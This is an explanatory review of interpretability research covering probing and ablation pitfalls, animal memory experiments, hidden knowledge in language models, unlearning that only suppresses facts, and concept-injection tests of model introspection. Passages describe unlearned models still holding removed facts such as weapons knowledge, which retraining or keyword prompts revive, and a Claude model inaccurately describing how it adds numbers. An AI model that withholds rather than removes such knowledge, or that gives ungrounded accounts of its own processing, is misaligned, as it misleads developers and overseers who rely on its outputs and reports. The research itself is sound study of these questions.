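Canby and colleagues suggest that this contrast may arise because the inspecting probes were not trained on anything like the erased activations. Swapping "boy" for "boys" gives an ordinary sentence, but no English noun has its number erased. The low score may therefore partly reflect the probes' errors on unfamiliar input. A high score can also mislead. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a newer method in two language models, but this means that a probe detected the intended change, and the rest of the network may respond to something the probe does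 not detect.

Later layers can also rebuild information that an ablation removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points.

The opposite problem is that removing a property can also remove information the network does use. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trained classifiers that did not use a certain property, so removing it from their activations should have made no difference. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the property was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". But contradictions often contain these words, and when the two were correlated in the data used to fit the probes, removing the property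 by repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier to guessing.

This happens because a probe for one property tends to give some weight to anything correlated with it. Take the two units with activations of 1 and 3, and suppose that only the second carries the property, while the network's answer depends on whether the first is above zero. If the probe has weights of 1 and 2, removing its direction changes the first unit from 1 to −0.4 and reverses the answer. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network had been using the property. Comparing the result with the effect of removing random directions would not reveal the mistake, because random directions have no special tendency to overlap with the ones the network uses.

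A network may also carry the same information by more than one route, which can hide the importance of each. Of the four networks that Sharma and colleagues trained on verb agreement, three fell to chance when the researchers blocked the link from the subject to the verb in the second layer. The fourth did not, because it also carried some of the information through the first layer. Its performance collapsed too when they blocked both links. The importance of a brain area can be hidden in a similar way, as when Jeurissen's monkeys recovered from the silencing of LIP within a session.

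Finally, an intervention can put a network into a state it never normally enters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a network's normal states for some category all lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. An experimenter who combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gets (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle, even though each coordinate is normal on its own.

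Grant and colleagues found that three popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, push language models' activations outside their normal range. This is often harmless, because later layers don't respond to the difference. In other cases it might activate a normally inactive pathway, which could produce the behaviour the experimenter predicted and so seem to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses on its own. Tiwari and colleagues partly guarded against this by checking how much they had disturbed the model. The shared features made up 5.7% of the size of the activations, while the 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9% and had less effect on the answers. The size of the disturbance therefore can't explain their result, though an unusual combination of features still might.

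### Interpreting a drop in performance, or no drop

If an ablation makes a network worse at a task, something in the removed activity mattered for that task at that layer. To conclude that the network uses the property itself, an experimenter should also show that the ablation does more damage than removing the same number of random directions, and that the damage remains when the property is no longer correlated with other things the task requires.

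The kind of mistake a network makes after an ablation is also evidence of what it lost. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from BERT, it began to put nouns and verbs where function words belonged, for example replacing "and" with "rotate". In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the ablation and 3,982 times afterwards. These errors point to a loss of information about parts of speech rather than to general damage.

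Ravichander and colleagues think that removing a property can be more informative when the network's performance stays the same than when it drops. If the network does its task equally well after the property is completely removed from a layer, it didn't need the property from that layer onwards, at least for the inputs tested. This doesn't show that earlier layers made no use of the property, or that the network wouldn't use it if another route failed.

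A null result also means little unless the same ablation does harm when it removes a property the network needs. Sharma and colleagues in effect tested this when they removed the directions that a probe used to identify the type of the matching bracket. The probe had been right every time, and closing a bracket correctly requires information about its type. Yet the ablation did far less harm than blocking the attention link. They conclude that the network uses this information in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But the network computes its answer from the residual stream, so the bracket's type has to pass through it, and the ablation probably failed to remove all of that information. Removing depth and distance in the same way had no effect, so this result is weaker evidence than it first appears.

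## Can information be present when every behavioural test fails?

The ablation Sharma and colleagues tried on their bracket networks probably left some of the information in place. Behavioural tests can miss information too, and people who say that a subject fails "every behavioural test" may mean quite different things.

People who say that information is present when every behavioural test fails may mean only that the subject failed the tests the experimenters ran. Those tests *missed* the information, and a better one might find it, as recognition tests often do when recall fails. They may instead mean that the information is *locked*, so that no ordinary test would find it. Nothing the subject could perceive or do would bring it out, but changing the subject's internal state would. Or they may mean that the information is *undetectable*, so that no test of any kind could reveal it.

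Experimenters often find information that earlier tests missed. It is much harder to show that no ordinary test could reveal a piece of information, since nobody can run them all. It is also unclear whether calling information undetectable is meaningful.

### Two ways to find food

In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists disagreed about what a rat learns when it finds food in a maze. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, describes how Clark Hull thought rats learned habits, each linking a stimulus to a movement, while Edward Tolman thought they learned the layout of the maze. Tolman's laboratory built a cross-shaped maze to test the two theories. In one task, rats had to reach the same place from opposite starting arms, and in the other they had to make the same turn from both. They learned the first task much faster. Later experiments found that either task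 could be easier, depending on factors such as how much training the rats had and what they could see around them.

Blodgett and McCutchan, who doubted Tolman's findings, introduced a version of the maze that a rat can solve in two ways. If the rat always starts in the north arm and the food is always in the west arm, it can learn either to go west or to turn right, and its behaviour will look the same. A generalisation test can distinguish the two by starting the rat in the south arm, where it must turn left to reach the old place and will go east if it repeats the old turn.

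Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, trained rats in such a maze for 14 days, with four trials a day. They gave each rat one test trial from the opposite arm on day 8 and another on day 16. Three minutes before each test trial, they injected either harmless salt water or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences neurons. The lidocaine went into either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus, on both sides of the brain.

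| Injection before the test trial | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Old place | Old turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Old turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Old place | Old place |

On day 16, the rats that Packard and McGaugh gave salt water turned out of habit, but rats whose caudate nucleus had been silenced with an anaesthetic still went to the old place. The anaesthetic couldn't have supplied the food's location, so the rats must have kept that information while the habit controlled what they did. If Packard and McGaugh had tested only the rats that received salt water, they might have concluded that the habit had replaced the rats' knowledge of the place, because the test trial showed only which knowledge controlled behaviour.

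The caudate group preferred the old place, which requires information about where it is. Losing the habit of making the old turn should not be enough to produce this preference. The maze offers only two choices, so a rat that doesn't make the old turn ends up at the old place whether it remembers it or not, but a rat that had only lost its habit should choose at random. The rats with a silenced hippocampus did this on day 8, apparently because they couldn't use what they knew about the place and hadn't yet formed a strong habit.

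Packard and McGaugh conclude that the hippocampus still held this information on day 16. The day 8 results make that likely, but no group had both areas silenced at once, so the day 16 results alone don't show where the information was.

The results also don't show that the rats' knowledge of the place was undetectable without the drug. An ordinary behavioural test might have revealed it. For instance, rats that still knew the place should learn to reach it from the south arm faster than rats that had learned the same turn in another room.

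### Faster relearning

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, used relearning to measure memory in the 1880s, with himself as the only subject. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then learned them again. His measure, called savings, is the share of the original effort that he no longer needed:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

Suppose someone takes 20 minutes to learn a list of syllables. A month later she can't recall any of them, but she relearns the list in 15 minutes. Her savings are 5/20, or 25%, so she must have kept something that a recall test missed.

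But she may also have become better at learning lists in general. To check, an experimenter can give her a new list of the same difficulty. If she learns it in 18 minutes, practice explains two of the five minutes she saved, and only the other three are evidence that she remembered the old list.

Relearning is a behaviour, so savings (faster relearning) can reveal information without anyone touching the brain. A researcher who claims that a memory is locked should therefore check that the subject relearns no faster than a beginner learns. Even if the check finds no difference, there might be a saving too small to measure.

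### Reactivating a memory with light

In 2015, Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT published a study of engrams, the physical traces of memories, in mice that seemed to have forgotten a frightening experience. The researchers altered the mice so that neurons active during a chosen period would start making a protein that lets blue light switch them on. They labelled cells this way in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, while the mice received foot shocks in a particular box. Immediately afterwards, they injected some mice with anisomycin, which disrupts the storage of recent memories by stopping cells from making new proteins. The others received salt water.

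A day later, the researchers returned the mice to the box. Frightened mice freeze, and the eight that had received anisomycin froze much less than the ten that had not (p < 0.005). The next day, the researchers put both groups in a different box for 12 minutes, with the light on for some three-minute periods and off for others. Both groups froze when the light was on but not when it was off. The groups did not differ reliably in how much they froze, although with so few mice the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. When the mice went back to the original box on the third day, without the light, the anisomycin group again froze less.

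The light did not cause freezing by itself. It had no effect on the same mice before they had any labelled cells, or on eight other mice that had received no shocks in the box, although their labelled cells had been active there. In another control, the researchers disrupted activity in CA1, a later stage of the hippocampus, during the shocks, so that the mice could not form the memory normally. Light did not make these mice freeze afterwards.

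The main result also held when the researchers labelled cells in CA1 instead (19 mice), and when they trained mice to fear a tone and labelled cells in the amygdala, an area important for fear (18 mice).

The group also looked for a physical difference that might explain the amnesia. In mice without anisomycin, the labelled cells had stronger incoming connections than their neighbours and more of the small spines where such connections form. Anisomycin prevented both changes. But the labelled cells were still unusually likely to connect to labelled cells in the next area, CA3. The researchers suggest that this pattern of connections stores the memory, while the stronger incoming connections let the sight or smell of the box reach it. If so, the light worked because it activated the labelled cells directly, without the need for stronger incoming connections.

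Critics can object that stimulation might create a response rather than retrieve a memory. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes how researchers can produce a false memory by presenting something new while they activate an engram. In the 2015 experiment, the mice received no shocks while the light was on, so the light can't have taught them a new fear in that way. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, a 2026 review, warns that such stimulation also changes the excitability of other neurons nearby, so reactivated engrams can't fully explain improvements in memory. But this effect on nearby neurons can't easily explain why only mice with a normally formed memory of the shocks froze.

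Freezing looks much the same whatever a mouse is afraid of, so the light may have set off fear without any memory of the box. Another of the group's experiments gives better evidence. The researchers let 22 mice explore a box without shocks and gave half of them anisomycin. Later they shocked the mice while using light to activate the cells labelled in that box. Both groups then froze in the box they had explored, without any light, but not in a different one. Another 13 mice that went through the procedure without light froze in neither box. The fear was new, so the stimulation helped to create a memory. But the mice feared the right box, so the labelled cells must still have carried information about it.

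Similar results come from mice that forgot without a drug. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers shocked mice at 17 days old, an age when mice normally form memories they later forget. At 63 days, the mice froze when light was shone on the cells labelled in infancy, but mice that had received no shocks did not. *Optogenetics*, a review of research on Alzheimer's disease, describes an experiment by Roy, Arons and colleagues on mice with an early form of the disease. Activating engram cells retrieved a lost memory, and using light to strengthen the connections into those cells restored long-term memory. A lasting recovery is harder to explain as a reaction to the light, because stronger connections don't by themselves determine what the mouse fears.

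These memories are the best candidates for locked information, but even the 2015 study doesn't fully establish that the memories it tested were locked. When the amnesic mice returned to the original box, some of the cells labelled during learning became active again, more often than chance would predict, so the box was evidently still activating part of the engram. A sensitive enough ordinary test, such as whether the mice would relearn the fear from fewer shocks, might have detected the memory.

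### Answers that a language model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that language models hold but don't express. They put about 1,700 questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, asking who someone had married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represented a musician. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model.

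To measure knowledge, they checked how well the model could rank the candidate answers:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

In one question, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. They compared each of two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. When they scored each answer by the probability that the model would generate it, "BMW" came first (BMW makes an engine called the B58), and the correct answer scored higher in three of the eight pairs. When they asked the model whether each answer was correct and used the probability of a yes, the correct answer scored higher in five. A linear probe, which read the model's activations after it had processed the question with a proposed answer, ranked all eight pairs correctly.

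Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score, such as the probe's, beats every score based on the model's output probabilities. The probe beat all three output-based scores they tried, for every model and every type of question. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

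For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the true answer to the list, and for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every incorrect answer, although the model had never produced it. Chance can't explain this. A question about a marriage had more than 200 different candidates, judging by the number of answers the researchers graded, so random scores would put the true one first less than 1% of the time.

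The knowledge might come from the probe rather than the model. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions and removed any that overlapped with the test, so it can't have memorised the answers. But it might have learned what a correct answer usually looks like. In training, its correct examples matched the dataset's own answers, while its incorrect ones came from the model at a setting that encourages unusual output. In the test, the added answer also came from the dataset and the others came from the model. It would help to add a wrong answer from the dataset, such as the author of a different book, and check that the probe doesn't also rank it above the model's answers.

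In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a control of this kind in a different test. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer (a token is the word or piece of a word that a model produces in one step). When the answer had at least two tokens, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. But a hint also carries information, so someone who hears that the 1900 Olympics took place in a city beginning with "P" may guess Paris without having known it.

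Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and the first token of its partner's, so that every token was a correct hint for one question and a misleading hint for the other. They also matched the hints by how likely the model was to start its answer with each one before any hint was given. Both kinds of hint usually changed the model's answer, but the four models they tested continued more confidently from the correct hint in 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. After the correction for guessing that Dulany and O'Connell applied to card sorting, these results suggest that the models recognised the correct start on only about 20% to 34% of questions.

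A simple hint can thus bring out some knowledge that ordinary questions miss. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest that the same may be true of hidden knowledge in general, which would mean that earlier tests missed knowledge that was accessible all along. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the text that came before it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, the model had to say both where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

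The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. When allowed to reason, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. When they chose from a list of answers, they did as well on the reverse questions as on the others.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a model had to pass only one of two storage tests but all four recall tests. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each recall test would fail at least one for 28% of facts (1 − 0.92⁴). But this can't explain why models were worse at producing the answers to reverse questions than at recognising those answers.

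Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in only one wording and without letting the models reason at length. Their results are good evidence that the models held information that sampling missed, but a different prompt might have elicited it.

### Facts that survive unlearning

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget facts, such as how to build weapons. Most of these "unlearning" methods train the model further so that it no longer gives the unwanted answers. A model that then fails every question on the topic may have lost the facts, or may only have stopped producing them.

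Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to distinguish removed information from withheld information. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, and split the facts into five groups of 157. They then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Learning the year of one event shouldn't reveal the year of an unrelated one. But if the model had learned to withhold such answers in general, retraining might reverse that for the fifth group too.

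For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group returned to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after both had the same retraining. Both models need to be retrained before they are compared, because retraining also teaches the format of the test. The 88% figure somewhat overstates the recovery, since a model that knew none of the facts could get a quarter of the multiple-choice answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, for example, the unlearned model would score 70.4% at that rate, and its recovery relative to guessing would be (70.4 − 25)/(80 − 25), or about 83%.

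The retraining might also have supplied the answers. Deeb and Roger checked this with made-up people and random birth years. After retraining on four of the five groups, a model that had not previously seen any of these facts scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, not far above guessing. They couldn't run the same check on historical events because every version of the model had already learned about them, but 628 other facts seem unlikely to reveal most of the missing ones.

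The method also works when researchers know the information is there. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Retraining quickly raised accuracy to 83%.

When Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays in the ordinary way and then applied two of their three unlearning methods, recovery after retraining was below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. The facts may have been removed, but Deeb and Roger point out that a model might also hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case retraining on some facts would not recover the others.

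This test resembles savings, but the model never relearns the facts it is tested on. Other researchers had measured how quickly a model relearned the very facts it had been trained to forget. Deeb and Roger object that such studies have no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many training steps a model would need if the facts were really gone. Ebbinghaus had a baseline because he could compare relearning an old list with learning a new one.

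Later work has found the same weakness in other methods and tests. In *BLUR* (2025), further training brought back some of the unlearned answers even when the new text had little to do with the topic, and more when it was closely related. Text on the topic may itself have supplied some of the answers. Text with little connection to the topic is less likely to have done so, but the score measured word overlap with a reference answer, so a model could also score higher by writing more normally. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising keywords in the prompt can revive supposedly forgotten knowledge. This requires no retraining, so some of this information was still in the model when earlier tests failed to detect it. Methods that prevented such recovery tended to damage the model's other knowledge.

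*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned networks with networks retrained without the unwanted data. The retrained networks are a useful baseline because a network may represent something about data it has never seen. Many unlearned networks passed the usual output tests but still differed internally from the retrained ones by a substantial amount, and information about the unwanted data remained recoverable.

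### Information that no test could reveal

Deeb and Roger also define what it would mean for unlearning to remove a fact completely. Suppose many networks were trained, half in worlds where the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 and half in worlds where it was founded in 1949. If, after unlearning, nobody could use a network's weights to guess better than chance which date was true in its world, the weights would carry no information about the date.

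Mathematically, the mutual information between the weights W and the answer Y would be zero:

I(W; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | W) = 0

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone examines the weights, and H(Y | W) is the average uncertainty afterwards. With two equally likely dates, H(Y) is 1 bit. If examining the weights always left an ideal examiner 90% sure of the date, H(Y | W) would be about 0.47 bits, so the weights would carry about 0.53 bits of information about the date.

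On this definition, information that no possible test could detect is a contradiction. If the weights carry information about the date, someone who examined enough networks from both kinds of world could in principle guess the date better than chance. The same reasoning applies to brains, as long as the possible tests include measuring the relevant states precisely.

One could say that information is undetectable by behavioural tests if it could never affect what the system does, even after an intervention. But an engineer could always connect a probe to a lamp and make the system signal whatever the probe found. That would show only that the information was there to read, since the engineer supplied the connection that lets it affect behaviour. Shining light on a mouse's labelled cells is more informative, because the mouse's own connections turn the cells' activity into freezing.

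The more modest claim that information is present but beyond any test people could carry out in practice does make sense. A long message encrypted with a 128-bit key still carries information about the original text, but nobody could try all 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) keys. If we saw someone encrypt the message, we can still have good reason to think the information is there. Before Deeb and Roger recovered any birthdays, they had a similar reason to believe that their model still held them, because they had not changed the layers that learned them. Without such knowledge of how a state came about, failing to find information gives no reason to think that it is hidden rather than gone.

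## Do a language model's reports depend on the states they describe?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude language models adds two-digit numbers. Some components estimated the sum while others computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned this description from people's writing, separately from learning to add.

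The people Nisbett and Wilson studied also explained their choices with theories they shared with everyone around them. But one wrong explanation doesn't show that a model's reports never depend on its internal states. To find out whether they do, researchers need to know the model's state when it gave the report, and the surest way is to create that state themselves.

### Four criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposes four criteria for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, unlike the description of addition. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would have differed if the state it describes had differed. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but if it picked up the phrase in training, it would say the same thing whatever its internal state.

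The state must influence the report internally, rather than through the model's own output. A model that keeps mentioning bread could reread its output and conclude that it was preoccupied with bread, but anyone else who read that output could conclude the same. Grounding and internality together come close to privileged access.

Lindsey's last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to represent internally that it is in a state before it reports that state. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" in response to the question, then add "love" because the stimulation made that word more likely. This report is accurate and grounded, and the influence is internal, but the model may not have represented the state as a thought about love.

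### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment uses a method called concept injection. To find the pattern of activations that goes with a word such as "bread", Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", records the activations h just before it answers, and subtracts the average for other words:

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

In a new conversation, Lindsey adds a multiple of this pattern to the residual stream at one layer while the model reads a question and answers it:

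h′ = h + s × v

If there were only two activations, and "bread" gave (3, 1) while other words averaged (1, 2), v would be (2, −1). With a strength s of 2, a state of (0, 4) would become (4, 2), and the text of the conversation would stay the same.

Researchers tell the model that they can inject thoughts into it, then ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about. A second model judges the answers. An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, says yes, and only then names the right concept. The required order excludes answers in which the model could have noticed the word in its own output.

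Lindsey tried this with 50 words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with nothing injected, the model never claimed to detect a thought. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have a 5% chance of giving no false alarms in 100 trials, but even 3% is far below 20%. The success rate may be slightly inflated, because Lindsey chose the settings that worked best.

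Lindsey tested two other explanations for the model's reports. The first is that the injected pattern may have just made the model more likely to say yes. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. The second is that the pattern may have inclined the model to talk about bread, and claiming to have detected bread was the easiest way to do so. In another version, Lindsey therefore told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could now mention bread either way, but it still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

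When Opus 4.1 succeeded, its report must have depended on the injected state, because it could not have got the word from the text. But it usually failed. In one failure, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the answer began, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The state had affected the model's wording but not its answer about whether it detected a thought. Successful reports also included details nobody could check, such as that the thought was "overly intense".

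Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with swapped faces. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The conversation was the same in both cases, but the model's answer changed with its earlier state.

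### Labels that the input gives away

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that researchers have been too quick to find introspection in experiments like these. They set two conditions for introspection. One is privileged access, which requires the report to depend on internal states beyond what the input supplies. The other is second-order computation, which requires the report to come from a state that represents something about another of the model's states, such as "my answer was a guess".

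They first examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who gave a model sentences about people's actions, some of them unethical, and recorded its activations. Ji-An's team labelled each sentence according to where its activations fell along a chosen direction, then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model did much better than chance, which the team took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

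The model may not have needed introspection to predict the labels, even though they were derived from its activations. If the direction separates ethical from unethical actions, the model can predict the labels by judging the actions. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the ethical labels before fitting the direction, so that it no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. In another version, the labels came from the main direction of variation in the activations. A probe that saw only the input embeddings, which the network had not yet processed, predicted these labels at least as well as the model did.

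They found the same problem in work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models false statements, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and measured how strongly the models held the true and false beliefs. Llama 3 70B predicted its own category with 46% accuracy for the true belief and 54% for the false one. A probe given only the input embeddings of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 55%.

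These controls remove the evidence for privileged access in both experiments. The drop after shuffling is weaker evidence that the models lack such access, because a direction fitted to random labels is an arbitrary mixture of activations. Even a person with excellent introspection couldn't report an arbitrary mixture of her neurons' firing rates.

### A prompt that imitates an injection

Concept injection meets the condition of privileged access, since the input is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues object that Lindsey's model may have detected only that something was unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials.

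To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the model's activations alone and told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. They couldn't run the experiment on Claude, because only Anthropic can alter its activations, so they used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but both models also often classified the manipulated prompt as an injection.

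That mistake is partly excusable, because the only other answer was that nothing had happened. When Singh and colleagues added "manipulated prompt" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers and failed with three. Singh and colleagues write that four open-weight models frequently mistook a manipulated prompt for an injection, but their evidence is uneven, since Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported any intervention.

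The models therefore didn't recognise injections *as* injections. But when they correctly detected one, they must still have been responding to their activations, because the text contained nothing odd. They just couldn't identify where the oddity came from. Similarly, most of the people who solved Maier's puzzle with the help of the swinging cord didn't know where their idea had come from. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what had caused them.

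### Why accuracy can't show second-order computation

Suppose a model has a simple rule that makes it say "my activations were altered" whenever the activations at some layer are unusually large. If injections always enlarge the activations and nothing else does, its reports will always be correct. They will also be grounded and internal. But the rule works much like a thermostat, and it need not represent the activations as activations.

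Every computation in a language model uses its hidden states. When a model calls a film review positive, its internal state causes that answer, but nobody concludes that the model is introspecting on how it represents the review. One can imagine ordinary detectors that would produce the same answers as any set of accurate self-reports, much as Anderson could always construct a rival to a theory of mental images. Accurate self-reports therefore can't show that second-order computation took place.

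Singh and colleagues suggest other evidence that could show that a state means "my processing is abnormal". The state should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and the rest of the model should use it, for example by hedging its answers. Researchers should also be able to separate the supposed content from any simpler cue, by enlarging the activations without injecting a concept and by injecting a concept without enlarging the activations.

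Introspection may not need this second condition. Singh and colleagues say they address only a strong notion of introspection, in which a system inspects its own states, and that other theories require less. Researchers can determine whether a report depends on the state it describes, which is a question about grounding, without deciding whether the model represents its own representations.

### Predicting one's own answers

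In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested models for privileged access without altering any activations. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and asked it questions such as what the second character of its answer to some prompt would be. They also trained other models on the same kind of examples, so that GPT-4o, for instance, learned to predict Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour.

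On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour raised its accuracy on Llama only to about 35%. Each model evidently had information about itself that the examples did not supply.

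Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might work out that it would say "Fuji" and then read off the "u". GPT-4o can't do this for Llama, because it might say "Everest" where Llama would say "Fuji". Two other results fit this explanation. In training, the models saw only their most likely answers, but their predictions also reflected how often they gave other answers. And when the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had no new training in self-prediction.

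When the question was about a long response, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, the models did no better than guessing the most common answer. They would have had to simulate many words before answering. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in when a user questioned its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

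Self-simulation gives a model privileged access to what it would say, but not to why. Similarly, a person can find out what she would call her next cat by imagining naming one, without knowing why that name came to mind.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested models that had no such training. Like Hu and Frank, they compared models' answers to questions about grammar with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, the answers did not match the model's own probabilities any better.

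Song and colleagues also controlled for how similar the models' probabilities were. Without this control, a model could appear to have self-knowledge just because the other model had learned the language differently, so the fairest comparison is with a nearly identical model. Song's result doesn't contradict Binder's, since Song's models had not been trained to describe themselves. The difference in tasks may also matter, because a model can simulate its next word during ordinary processing, but to report its preference between two sentences, it would have to compare the probabilities of two whole strings.

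### Preferences learned from choices

A model that explains its decision should be able to report what influenced that decision. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary agents. One agent was Macbeth, who chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, and Macbeth always preferred the flat with the higher weighted sum. They showed the models 50 of each agent's choices but never the weights.

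The researchers then estimated the weights behind the models' new choices, much as Morris and colleagues had done with people choosing homes. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table shows how closely these reports matched the weights the trained models used.

| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the choice training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
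| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after practice in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain the result in the second row, because Macbeth was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. For the third row, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half the agents and tested them on the other half. The final correlations are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people.

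Practice also improved reports about preferences that the models already had. For agents that were not in the choice training, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are weaker evidence of access to a decision process, because a model that uses common sense to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean can use the same common sense to say what he would care about.

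Even when the preferences are random, a model's reports may not depend on the preferences that guide its choices. While learning to choose for Macbeth, the model may also have learned separately that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and repeated this when asked. Plunkett and colleagues leave this possibility open. Singh and colleagues add that anyone who could sample enough of the model's choices could also estimate the preference weights, as the researchers did.

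In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a common cause of the choices and the reports. They repeated the choice training with Qwen3 32B, without ever training it to report its weights. After 1,000 steps, its choices matched the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, both correlations were high (0.92 and 0.83).

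The researchers removed the trained changes a few layers at a time and found that the later version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier in the network. This may have made the preferences available to the parts that produce descriptions. A smaller model, with 14 billion weights, could not report its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

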